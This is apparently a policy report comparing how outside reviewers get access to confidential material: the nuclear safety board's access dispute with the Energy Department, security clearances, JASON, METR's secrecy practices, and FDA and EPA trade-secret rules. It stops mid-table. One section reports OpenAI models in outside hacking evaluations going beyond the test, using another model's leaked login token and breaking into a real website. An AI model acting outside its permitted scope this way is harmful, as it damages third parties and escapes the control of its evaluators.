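In December 2019 Congress amended the board's statute to require "prompt and unfettered access" instead of "ready access". Congress confirmed that the board could see deliberative material, oversee worker safety and enter facilities in every hazard category. It also made clear that a person could be denied information only if they lacked a clearance or did not need the information. It required both the board and the secretary to report denials to Congress twice a year.

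The department replaced its order with Order 140.1A in June 2020. The board's chairman had read a draft and written that it would resolve the board's statutory concerns. NNSA had also agreed to let the board's staff back into the Pantex meetings on a trial basis, only as observers, but kept the right to exclude them.

That October, GAO reported that several provisions of the 2018 order had been inconsistent with the law even before Congress amended the law. The department replied that GAO had no basis for this conclusion, and GAO answered that the provisions either contradicted the statute or had no counterpart in it.

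By then a new order had replaced the old one, but GAO also found two problems that the new order had not solved. Some lawyers at the department and NNSA suggested that the secretary could use the clause about a person's duties to deny information for reasons beyond ordinary need-to-know. The other problem was delay. At Savannah River, NNSA required five senior managers to review every document before it went to the board's headquarters. NNSA's median response time there rose notably after May 2018, although it had received only about 550 requests since January 2017. The department's cleanup office at the same site, which let contractors answer directly, received about 3,700 requests over the same period, and its delays grew less.

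At Los Alamos, the cleanup office had the slow procedure and NNSA had the quick one, so the approval procedure seems a likelier cause of the delays than the sensitivity of weapons work. Complaining to the secretary still worked in 2020, when the board wrote about late documents at both sites and the department supplied most or all of them shortly afterward.

GAO recommended a written agreement between the two agencies, and in 2021 Congress directed them to make one. They signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022 and a supplement in June. The two documents covered routine matters such as access to safety meetings, schedules and site databases, and how the board would see proposed changes to safety rules.

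### One member left, and new instructions

On October 17, 2025, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Energy Secretary Chris Wright that its acting chairman, Thomas Summers, would leave when his term ended the next day, unless the president directed otherwise. His departure left Patricia Lee as the only member. nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a reposted appeal by activists, notes that the board cannot issue formal recommendations without a quorum. Before leaving, Summers arranged to delegate some of his authority, including the power to set reporting requirements.

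The board said some career officials at the department cited the missing quorum as the reason for not answering certain requests. It replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum and that the law allows it to delegate functions to its staff. The missing quorum might matter if the board tried to issue a recommendation, but it is a weaker reason to withhold documents from the staff, who do most of the reviewing. It also cannot explain earlier delays. The department had originally promised the board a new nuclear safety order by December 2024, ten months before Summers left.

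Lee (2026) told Congress in January 2026 that the secretary had not formally denied the board any information in the previous six months. But the board's staff had spent five months trying to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada. The laboratory is for subcritical experiments, which test nuclear material without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. During the delay, before the staff could comment, NNSA's leaders conditionally exempted the laboratory from certain fire and life-safety requirements. By Lee's account, NNSA's own expert analysis had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable.

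On March 10, 2026, a senior official from NNSA and another from the cleanup office sent the department's field office managers a memorandum with new instructions. Employees were not to provide information if they thought the board's request might be outside its authority, or were unsure. They had to tell the board that they needed to review the request, then refer it to headquarters and the department's lawyers. The memorandum would override any conflicting existing orders until the department rewrote them.

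The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) attached the full memorandum to a letter to Wright on April 29, so readers can compare the department's arguments with the board's objections. The officials wrote that field offices had complained about requests beyond what the law allowed. They stressed that the board only advises, and that its staff cannot direct operations. They said that the department must also protect the executive privileges of the president and the secretary. They drew three limits on what the board could see or review:

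- **Drafts.** The officials argued that the board may review only standards already in force, and they forbade employees to provide draft standards or deliberative information. The board pointed to the 2019 amendments, which forbid it to publish deliberative information that it receives. That rule would make little sense if the board had no right to receive any.
- **Nuclear weapons.** The officials cited a provision that excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions. The board quoted the next sentence, which gives it any information about atomic weapons that it needs for its other work. It does not oversee weapon design, but it does oversee the safety of assembling and dismantling weapons at Pantex.
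- **Other facilities.** The officials said that the board has no authority over facilities that are not defense nuclear facilities, and they claimed that the secretary may deny access on that ground. The board replied that the law lets it judge what information it needs.

The department's claim about other facilities is the hardest to dismiss. The board's authority has limits, and a reviewer that could define its own authority might keep expanding it. But a report about a whole site may mix facts about nuclear and non-nuclear buildings, and the host can remove relevant facts along with irrelevant ones.

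The board's acting general counsel had raised these objections with the department's and NNSA's lawyers on March 18 and asked for a meeting, but the lawyers had not responded by April 29. In the April letter, Lee asked Wright to answer within 30 days, either with a plan to provide the missing items or with his own formal decision to deny them.

### Eight refusals

Wright had not answered when the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) sent Congress its next report on July 10. Lee listed eight requests that the department had explicitly denied between January and June. They can be sorted by the reason the department gave:

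| Type of reason | What the department withheld | Its explanation, as the board reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-decisional | Weekly reports from the field office at Y-12, a weapons plant in Oak Ridge | They contain deliberative or pre-decisional information |
| Pre-decisional and outside jurisdiction | Meetings that set priorities for upgrading buildings and equipment | They are pre-decisional and largely concern facilities the board does not oversee |
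| Internal | A regular safety call between NNSA and its sites | It is only for NNSA staff and contractors |
| Internal | Expert reviews supporting two permanent safety exemptions at Pantex | They are strictly for internal purposes |
| Outside jurisdiction | Parts of managers' reports from the Nevada site, and startup notices | The removed passages do not concern defense nuclear facilities |
| Outside jurisdiction | Parts of a schedule for the Nevada site's safety documents | The removed passages do not concern defense nuclear facilities |
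| Outside jurisdiction | Schedules of subcritical experiments | They go beyond the board's mission and focus |
| None stated | Meetings to plan those experiments | After an "internal review", NNSA decided not to invite the board |

The department did not claim in any of these cases that a particular person lacked a clearance. It came closest to claiming that the board's staff did not need the information when it gave explanations about jurisdiction, but those apply to the board as a whole. This is the wide reading of the law that GAO had warned about in 2020. Calling information "internal" is an especially weak reason to refuse an outside reviewer, since most of what a host knows about its own safety is internal.

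Some of the refusals were partial. NNSA gave the board the slides from its safety call and redacted copies of the Nevada reports. Lee objected that the slides left out some of what people said on the call, and that the redactions hid information needed to judge safety at nuclear facilities. Outsiders cannot check the claim about the redactions without seeing the missing passages, but the board's staff had received the full reports for years and had some idea of what was removed.

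In at least six of the eight cases, the department withdrew something the board's staff had previously received or attended. Staff had observed the meetings on upgrades, for example, for a decade. The withdrawals began before the March memorandum, so it cannot have caused the first ones, though it did give field offices a rule to cite. On January 28, NNSA refused to restore access to the safety call. The next day, it stopped sending the Nevada managers' reports without telling the board.

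### Silence as refusal

Lee also listed 17 items as constructive denials, because the department had neither provided them nor refused to. They were three older commitments, five reports the department had failed to deliver since January, and nine overdue staff requests. Lee acknowledged that events had made two of the staff requests moot. She also reported that the department had met three of the board's reporting requirements during the period.

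One of the missing reports concerned the plants at Savannah River that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The board had recommended safety improvements there, and the department had rejected the recommendation. The board then required annual reports so that it could at least follow the department's own progress in protecting workers. Such requirements are legally binding, but the department missed the April 4, 2026 deadline. It also missed the deadlines for a report on preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions and for its response to an investigation at Pantex, in which the board had found 19 ways to improve safety.

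Several staff requests had been pending since 2025. In Nevada, NNSA cut off the staff's access to site databases in February 2026 and told them in March that their request to restore it was under review. By July it had given them no further explanation. A host that keeps a request under review can withhold access indefinitely without having to defend a refusal.

### The reviews that could not be done

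The missing information stopped or weakened the board's work in four areas:

- **Electrical testers at Pantex.** Workers use these devices on nuclear explosives, and stray electrical energy from a tester could create a serious hazard. The board's staff asked for 33 documents and held two rounds of discussions with NNSA and its contractors in January and February. On March 11, the day after the memorandum, NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. It had not reported a conclusion by July, and the review could not go ahead.
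- **Permanent exemptions at Pantex.** NNSA approved requests to exempt two projects from basic nuclear safety requirements. Without the expert reviews behind the approvals, the board could not properly judge whether the exemptions had a sound technical basis.
- **New safety rules.** The department was rewriting many of its safety regulations and directives, and did not show the board large numbers of the drafts. The staff asked for proposed changes to the rule that protects workers from radiation. They also asked for a memorandum about dropping the principle that exposures should be as low as reasonably achievable. They received neither.
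- **Plutonium pit production.** Pits are the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. The department completed a special study of their production but did not give it to the board, and it also withheld a draft plan for improving production. The instructions for that plan mentioned reducing safety requirements.

The board knows of documents it cannot see and decisions it could not advise on. Lee did not claim that any of this had caused an accident, but she argued that the risk was greater because the department was increasing production and changing its rules at the same time. Without the documents, neither the board nor anyone else outside the department can say whether the new rules and exemptions are safe.

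### Reactions since July 2026

The dispute has since drawn attention outside Washington. The activists' appeal reposted in August claimed that the department had denied the board access to weapons facilities. This overstates what Lee reported. Her list covers meetings, documents and databases, and does not mention an inspector being turned away from a building.

nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026), a repost of a Source NM article, reports that a bipartisan committee of the state's legislature unanimously approved letters about the problem on September 16. One was addressed to Wright, and another to both Wright and President Trump. The committee asked for immediate federal intervention and complained about the rollback of safety requirements as well as the obstruction of oversight. On November 23 Neugeboren (2026), in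 *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, still described the board's access to the Nevada site as incomplete, citing Lee's summer letter to Congress.

### What the law gave the board

Lee could cite specific words in the statute to show that the department was reopening arguments about access to drafts and workers that Congress had settled in 2019. A reviewer who relies on custom cannot do this when the host changes its mind. The 2022 memorandum of understanding helped in a similar way, because it recorded routine access that the department could otherwise have called a courtesy.

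The duty to report denials also put the dispute on the public record, where legislators and journalists could learn which documents were missing, who had refused them and why. But the duty covers only written requests to the secretary that the secretary has denied, so a department that never answers can argue that there is nothing to report. Lee addressed this problem by sending the staff's unanswered requests to Wright himself in April and reporting his silence as refusal in July. A law or contract could prevent the problem by setting a deadline after which an unanswered request counts as denied. It could also require the host to name one of the permitted grounds whenever it refuses.

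Neither the statute nor the memorandum made the department comply. The board cannot punish the department for withholding a document, so it depends on Congress to use hearings, funding or new legislation. Congress took 19 months to amend the law after the 2018 order, and a delay that long can make access much less useful once the board regains it. In December 2025 the board's staff were due to receive a list of regulations that the department was considering letting expire. They still had not received it in May 2026, when the department issued a rule that added expiry provisions to several of its regulations.

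The board's staff discovered several of the 2026 withdrawals only when a report stopped arriving or they could no longer open a database. A reviewer can notice such trouble earlier by keeping a list of every standing meeting, regular report and login, and the dates of each request and reply. If one office starts taking longer to reply while another with similar work does not, the reviewer should ask what has changed in the approval procedure before the delays become refusals.

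## Vetting expert reviewers and guarding what they see

In its 2026 dispute with the nuclear safety board, the Department of Energy did not claim that any of the board's staff lacked a clearance. Outside scientists who advise the government are easier to keep out, because no office or statute entitles them to see secrets and the executive branch must find them trustworthy before they can start. AI companies have no clearance system, and the evaluators themselves do much of the vetting.

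### How an expert gets a clearance

A person can apply for an American security clearance only if a federal agency, or a company with a classified contract, sponsors them and explains why the work requires access. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, then carries out most background investigations. For a Top Secret clearance, its investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them.

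A government adjudicator reads the results and decides by applying 13 guidelines, which cover foreign influence, finances, alcohol, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information, among other things. The adjudicator must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. Normally only U.S. citizens are eligible, which rules out many scientists at American universities. A foreign expert can at most get a limited authorization for particular material.

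The Department of Energy grants its own clearances for nuclear weapons data. The defense act for fiscal year 2026, in a text reproduced by the National Academies, requires the energy secretary to run a counterintelligence polygraph program to reduce the risk of disclosures of classified information. The act also refers to a National Academy of Sciences review, which concluded in 2003 that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees.

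A 2004 law set a target of 60 days, on average, for the fastest 90 percent of security clearance cases, but in 2024 the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases took about eight months. An expert who doesn't already have a clearance is therefore of little use to a review that has to finish in a summer.

A cleared expert must also have a need-to-know for each secret. Under the rules, a person refused a clearance can ask for the reasons and appeal, but this procedure does not cover need-to-know. A host can therefore usually deny a cleared scientist access to one file without changing the clearance.

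After a breach, the reviewer can lose the clearance and any job that depends on it. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for unauthorized disclosure of defense information, and the Atomic Energy Act allows a life sentence for passing on nuclear weapons data with intent to injure the United States. The government can also sue. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let it take the profits from a former CIA officer's book because he had published without the review he had agreed to. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

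### The executive's discretion after *Egan*

Courts rarely second-guess a clearance decision. The leading case concerns Thomas Egan, who worked at a Navy base that refitted Trident submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his past drinking, his criminal record and his failure to disclose part of that record, and then dismissed him because the job required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints.

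In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that the employment board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying a security clearance. The board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and whether it had followed its procedures. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, that the decision is a prediction about future behavior, and that the president's power to control secrets comes mainly from his constitutional role as commander in chief.

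The ruling has limits. The Court described judges as reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests Congress could let others review clearance decisions. Some courts have also heard claims that an agency's clearance decision violated the Constitution. But an expert whose only complaint is that an adjudicator judged them wrongly has almost no recourse outside the executive branch.

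### JASON chooses its own members

JASON began without a statutory charter. "They just formed themselves, back in 1960," the group's historian Ann Finkbeiner says in WJCT's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*. A group of physicists won Pentagon money to spend that summer on technical problems arising from the Cold War, and they kept coming back. Lobner (2019) puts membership at about 20 at first and about 40 by the 1970s. The group has since grown to about 70 members, many of whom are not physicists.

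JASON's existing members choose new ones. This matters because a host that cannot control a review's findings may still be able to control who writes them. In 2002 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which then oversaw JASON, tried to choose new members, and JASON refused. According to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019), the group faced closure until the Pentagon changed how the group was administered. JASON then answered to a more senior Pentagon research office, and the nonprofit MITRE Corporation managed it.

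The Pentagon's own advisory boards have no such protection. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed every member of the Defense Policy Board, which advises on strategy, as part of a review of all the department's advisory bodies. He said he wanted them to match the administration's priorities. La Opinión's *El Pentágono, luego de un año, anuncia una nueva Junta de Política* (2026) reports that the department didn't announce the 15 replacements until June 2026. One of them was the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has stakes in several Pentagon contractors. The department also merged two boards of technical advisers into one, as Edwards reports in *Mitch Nikolich, James Gosler Join DOW Science, Technology & Innovation Board* (2026).

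Even so, JASON can choose only people the government is willing to clear. A group that elects its own members may also come to share blind spots. But JASON's long appointments help the group remember earlier problems and solutions, as Kemp, Prince and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise*, a talk to research universities. Long appointments also mean that most members already have a clearance when a request arrives.

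### From request to report

An agency that wants a JASON study places a task order, a small contract under an umbrella contract between the Pentagon and MITRE, according to an official cited in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019). The umbrella contract lets any agency order a study without negotiating from scratch, but it produces no studies by itself. JASON has worked this way for the CIA, the NNSA and the Census Bureau.

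MITRE prepares the proposals, arranges the meetings, provides classified rooms and computers, and coordinates the final reports. The members hear from agencies at a spring meeting and do most of their work over about six weeks in San Diego in the summer. A full study produces a long report, and a "letter" study produces a short one.

The time limit can narrow what a review covers. For 2019, a Senate committee wanted JASON to assess the NNSA's research on how plutonium ages. According to JASON's letter report, the request was too broad for one summer, so the NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff agreed to split it. The first part would cover only what had changed since an earlier study. Readers of a short report like this should check which questions it left for later.

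The sponsor receives the report and largely decides who else may read it. FAS noted in 2020 that most of JASON's work is classified or otherwise restricted. The sponsor may publish an unclassified summary of a classified study, but an unclassified report isn't necessarily public. The Department of Agriculture refused to release a 2016 study on estimating crop production, saying it was part of the department's deliberations. According to FAS, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency gave the same reason for withholding an unclassified report called "Counterspace", and said the report also contained information subject to arms export controls.

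### Two disputes about nuclear weapons

In 1995 the Clinton administration was deciding what a treaty banning nuclear tests should forbid. Some officials at the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories wanted it to allow small explosions, equivalent to as much as 500 tons of TNT. The Department of Energy asked JASON whether the United States needed them. The study group, which included experienced weapons designers, reported in August that the country could have high confidence in the weapons it planned to keep, provided it had a strong program of inspection and research. It found that explosions too small to test the boosting stage, in which fusion fuel increases the yield, would be of limited value. On August 11 President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions. He had other advice too, but the study had weakened the technical case for allowing small explosions.

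The other dispute is about plutonium pits. FAS's *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that the pit is part of a hydrogen bomb's first stage, and that if this stage produces too little energy, the second fails completely. Plutonium's own radioactivity slowly damages it. If old pits were about to become unreliable, the United States would have to make new ones soon.

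JASON has reached different emphases over 20 years:

- In 2006 it found that most types of first stage had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years".
- Its letter report of 2019, the shortened first part of the Senate's request, urged the NNSA to re-establish pit production "expeditiously".
- In March 2026 it completed a full study that Congress had ordered. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), the unclassified summary, finds that the plutonium appears to be "aging slowly" and that the observed degradation does not call present weapons performance into question.

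Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, points out that the NNSA had partly relied on the 2019 letter to justify its production plans. Congress has required the agency to be able to make 80 pits a year, and the agency's working estimate for one of the two plants, at Savannah River, is $25 billion. The 2026 findings may therefore make the program harder to defend, at least on the grounds that existing pits are aging.

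The NNSA first tried to keep those findings from the public, although both earlier studies had come with public summaries. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the production plan, had requested JASON's summary under the Freedom of Information Act. In July 2026 it received a document with a cover marked "Unclassified" and its two pages of text missing. The redacted copy cites exemption (b)(5), which protects internal deliberations. In the group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), the physicist Dylan Spaulding asked whether the agency was suppressing analysis that ran against its program.

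On August 7 the agency released the whole summary but not the full report. The text shows that Spaulding had reason to be suspicious, but also that not everything in the missing pages was awkward for the NNSA. JASON supports building production capacity that "may be needed" for future aging problems. It also reports that some aging effects appeared in tests after 2010, that reliable predictions need more experiments, and that new assessments for each weapon should be ready by fiscal year 2030.

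After the release, Spaulding argued in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) that the study found no risk to the existing stockpile from aging. That goes further than the summary, which affirms present performance but does not settle how long the pits will last. Still, nothing in the summary supports a claim that aging makes new pits urgent today. Without the full report, outsiders cannot see how much the weapon types differ.

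### The 2019 cancellation

JASON's umbrella contract was due to expire on March 31, 2019. The Pentagon had started a competition for a new five-year contract in November 2018 and planned to announce the winner in mid-March. Instead, on March 28, a contracting officer wrote to MITRE to cancel the competition. Hilton (2019) explained in *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* that the Pentagon's research office now needed only one study, on electronic warfare, so a new umbrella contract did "not make economic sense at this time".

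The explanation may have been true of that office, but it left out the other agencies that used the contract. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA* reported that the NNSA alone was planning three studies, on the cybersecurity of operating equipment, the detection of nuclear explosions and plutonium aging. NNSA head Lisa Gordon-Hagerty told a House hearing in April that she knew the Pentagon had taken some action and that she had asked her staff to find out more.

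Steven Aftergood, who tracked government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, suspected that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a part. He presented this as speculation, and no document has confirmed it. The official who had explained the contract to him did not know the reason, and the research office refused to discuss it. The Navy had abolished its research advisory committee that same spring. This fits Aftergood's view that agencies were cutting back on independent advice, but it does not show what the motive was in JASON's case.

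Gordon-Hagerty rescued JASON on April 25, when the NNSA offered it an eight-month contract to start in June. Defense Daily later put the contract's value at $5 million. In May, Democrats and Republicans from both chambers wrote to the acting defense secretary that the cancellation could damage national security, and asked for a permanent home for JASON.

Congress responded in the next defense act with a section titled *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019), which told the defense secretary to "seek to engage" JASON continuously and to seek an arrangement that other agencies could use. Each agency must pay the full cost of its own studies, including a share of the overhead. The secretary may not terminate the arrangement until 180 days after notifying Congress and explaining where the government could get comparable advice. FAS (2019) noted that management would also move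 from the research office to the Pentagon's acquisition office.

This law recognizes JASON as a private group but does not charter it, and it gives JASON no right to information and no guaranteed budget. It restricts termination but does not mention letting a contract run out, which is how the 2019 crisis began. The Pentagon requested no money for JASON for fiscal year 2021, so the House added $3 million for overhead.

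In 2021 MITRE won a new contract worth up to about $47 million. It was the only bidder, according to the contract database HigherGov, and by March 2026 agencies had used 98 percent of the money. The Pentagon extended the contract to August 27, 2026, and in May it began looking for a successor. According to the notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, the Pentagon planned to limit the competition to research centers tied to the government or to universities because the work had to be unbiased. JASON again depended on a Pentagon office finishing a competition in time. According to Bill Sponsor, a section of the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would modify the group's advisory role.

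### How METR protects developers' secrets

An AI evaluator signs a contract with the developer and mostly has to satisfy the developer that it can keep a secret. It needs no official finding that its staff are trustworthy. How much they see depends on the contract.

METR has published a description of its precautions, accurate as of February 17, 2026. METR checks the backgrounds and references of the people it hires, then trains each of them individually, with mock questioning about confidential matters. It does not describe anything as intrusive as a government investigation into debts, relatives and foreign contacts.

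Most of METR's effort goes into limiting what each employee knows. It sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", and labels documents and chat channels by level. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which company is involved. Only the researchers evaluating the model can see what it writes, and they work in a private copy of METR's code.

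The policy also covers less obvious leaks. An employee who truthfully tells a journalist that METR has no access to one company's model may help the journalist work out whose model METR can access. A meeting title on a room display or a bet on a public prediction market can also reveal a project. METR logs slips and near-misses and reviews them.

METR requires physical security keys or similar login methods, restricts most services to approved devices and monitors its systems for unusual access. It tests and audits its security at least once a year, and outside experts give it ongoing feedback. It also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an auditor examined the design of its controls at one point in time. This is weaker evidence than an audit of whether the controls worked over several months.

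These measures also keep some useful information from the public. METR's staff may comment on a specific point, such as a missing part of a company's safety policy, if public information supports it. But METR asks them to avoid broad statements, such as that no company has a model close to some capability, except in official communications. The rule is sensible because a well-informed person's offhand remark could reveal an unreleased model. But it also keeps some of the people who know most about AI capabilities from correcting a false public impression.

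### OpenAI's response to accidents in outside tests

In two outside tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models posed a danger by acting on the real internet. The testers had asked them to break into simulated computer networks, a standard way to measure hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) described both cases on August 4.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and switched off a safeguard to measure their full ability. It did not explicitly tell them what they could do online. It found 19 events that went beyond the test, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model used a login token that another company's model had left in public view. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

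The other case occurred at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Irregular had meant to cut the models off from the internet but misconfigured the environment. A target's made-up name happened to match a real website, and a model broke into that site.

OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards in outside tests, and what it expects of testers on isolation, passwords, monitoring and stopping a test. Three days later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls for the company's own work on a more capable model, Astra, and said the company would give outside testers "recommended security controls" for higher-risk evaluations. These August statements announce a review and recommendations for testing environments, not finished rules. Neither covers background checks for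 evaluators' staff.

Such controls could make outside testing safer, but they could also exclude small evaluators who cannot afford them, or let a developer reject a test it dislikes by calling the setup insecure. OpenAI could help by publishing the controls and applying them to its own tests. In a separate incident shortly before, its models had exploited the AI company Hugging Face, so keeping tests in-house does not remove the danger.

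### Leaks and the exclusion of critics

A few expert reviewers add little to the number of people who could leak secrets, though hosts are right that each one adds some risk. Daniel Ellsberg, who copied the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War and gave it to the press in 1971, had access as an analyst at RAND, a research organization that worked for the Pentagon. But about four million Americans were eligible for access to classified information in 2019, compared with JASON's membership of about 70. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who also leaked secrets, had access through ordinary jobs as a soldier and a contractor.

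A scientist who advises several agencies may know more than an employee who sees one program, so the number of people is not the only consideration. That is a reason to divide up the material, as METR does, and to let reviewers read the most sensitive files only at the host's site, though not a good reason to refuse review altogether.

Reviewers also have reason to fear that vetting can silence critics. J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission in 1949 against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the commission revoked his clearance, about a day before it was due to expire. His opposition to the bomb was among the original charges, although the commission based its decision on his character and associations. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision in 2022 because the process had been flawed.

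In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke access for a list of named opponents, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. That December, a federal judge temporarily blocked the order as it applied to Zaid. These cases show that a government can use clearances against people it dislikes, but not that adjudicators routinely screen experts for their opinions. For most scientists, the citizenship rule and the months of waiting are probably larger obstacles, and they shrink the pool of experts even when everyone acts in good faith.

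The organizers of a review can reduce both problems by letting the reviewing body choose its reviewers and by keeping a group of them cleared in advance. The host can still object to an individual, but should have to do so in writing, by a deadline, on a stated security ground, and to an official outside the program under review. It is a warning sign if a known critic's case stays pending for months after colleagues with similar backgrounds have been approved, or if the host objects to an expert by citing their publications but no security concern.

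## Handing trade secrets to a regulator under the rules at FDA and EPA

JASON's scientists and METR's evaluators see what a sponsor or developer agrees to show them, but drug and chemical companies have less choice about what they show regulators. To sell a new drug, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its formula, manufacturing process and trial results. To make a new chemical, a company must first describe it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Much of this material would be valuable to rivals. Federal law restricts what officials may do with it, but lists circumstances in which they must release it even without the company's consent.

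### The general rules for officials

The broadest restriction is the Trade Secrets Act, found in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021). A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be removed from their job. The act covers official decisions as well as leaks, so an agency head cannot simply choose to publish a company's secrets. However, Congress can authorize disclosure in another statute.

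Prosecutors rarely use the act. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page of federal enforcement data, showed two prosecutions under the act in fiscal year 2026, as of August. That may mean few officials leak, or that few leaks lead to charges.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request government records. Its Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from someone else. The exemption does not require the agency to withhold this information, but the Trade Secrets Act usually does.

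For decades, courts mostly treated commercial information as confidential if its release was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm or to make it harder for the government to get such information in future (Public Citizen, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*).

The Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm requirement in 2019. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual grocery stores received in food stamp payments. The lower courts ordered the department to release the data because the stores would not suffer substantial competitive harm. The Court reversed them by 6 votes to 3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) reports the holding that commercial information is confidential "at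 least" where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. By saying "at least," the Court left open whether a company always needs the assurance. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the three justices who dissented in part, would still have required some genuine harm.

The ruling made it easier for companies to keep their filings secret, because proving that it keeps a document private is much easier for a company than proving that a rival would profit from reading it. A 2016 amendment to FOIA still requires an agency to foresee some harm from releasing a record before it withholds it, so proof that the company keeps the document private may not be enough.

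### Drug applications at FDA

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also prohibits anyone from revealing a trade-secret method or process learned through FDA's legal powers, or using it for personal advantage. The exceptions are disclosures to the health department's staff, to courts hearing cases under the act, and to Congress. A separate provision lets FDA share confidential information with a contractor who needs it for FDA's work, provided the contractor takes the security precautions FDA requires.

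FDA's regulations define a trade secret more narrowly than the general federal definition does. They limit it to a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device directly related to production, such as a method for purifying a drug. Business plans and unpublished trial results usually fall into a wider category, confidential commercial information, which covers valuable data that a company customarily keeps to itself. FDA generally decides what to withhold when someone requests the record or when the agency prepares a document for publication, and a company cannot decide this for FDA by marking pages "confidential".

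FDA also consults advisory committees of outside doctors, statisticians and other experts. It normally appoints these experts as special government employees, so the Trade Secrets Act applies to them. They may use confidential records only for their FDA work, and FDA can close the part of a meeting that would reveal a trade secret. Unlike a JASON member, a committee member needs no security clearance to read a company's trial data, though FDA checks for financial conflicts of interest.

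While FDA is considering a company's application, it normally does not publicly confirm that the application exists unless the company has already announced it. Within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient, FDA must publish the main records of its decision, including its scientists' reviews, with the secrets removed. In 2025 it also began publishing its letters rejecting applications.

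The underlying trial data are harder to get. The drug law makes unpublished safety and effectiveness data available on request after certain events, such as the company abandoning its application or FDA becoming free to approve the first generic copy, though FDA may still withhold the data in "extraordinary circumstances". Until one of those events occurs, a requester has to overcome Exemption 4. The journalist Charles Seife sought trial records for eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug that FDA approved in 2016 after its advisory committee voted against it. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld FDA's redactions because disclosure could foreseeably harm the company's commercial interests.

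### One chemical notice from start to finish

EPA makes companies do more to justify secrecy. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which Congress amended heavily in 2016, requires a company to submit a premanufacture notice before it makes a new chemical. According to an article on Mondaq, first published by the American College of Environmental Lawyers, these notices are often hundreds of pages long. They cover the chemical's identity, toxicity, manufacture, uses and possible releases into the environment.

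#### Marking the secrets

The company files two versions, one complete and one with its claimed secrets removed. It has to make each claim when it files. Under the act, as printed in the U.S. Code, the company must state that:

- it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information confidential;
- no other federal law requires disclosure;
- it has a reasonable basis to conclude that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm;
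- it has a reasonable basis to believe that others could not readily discover the information by reverse engineering.

The third point resembles the competitive harm test that the Supreme Court later dropped for FOIA. A chemical company must still assert such harm, even though a company resisting an ordinary FOIA request may not have to. A company official must certify that the statement is true. If the company wants to hide the chemical's exact identity, it must also supply a generic name that describes the structure as specifically as possible without revealing the secret.

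The company must give reasons for many of its confidentiality claims. But the act exempts several kinds of information that companies particularly want to protect, including manufacturing processes, customers, production volumes, the recipe of a mixture and a new chemical's identity before it goes on sale. Once the company offers the chemical for sale, a claim to keep its identity secret needs supporting reasons and review.

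#### Who may read the full version

EPA's own staff read the complete notice. The act also names other readers and sets conditions for each:

| Reader | Condition | Notice to the company |
|---|---|---|
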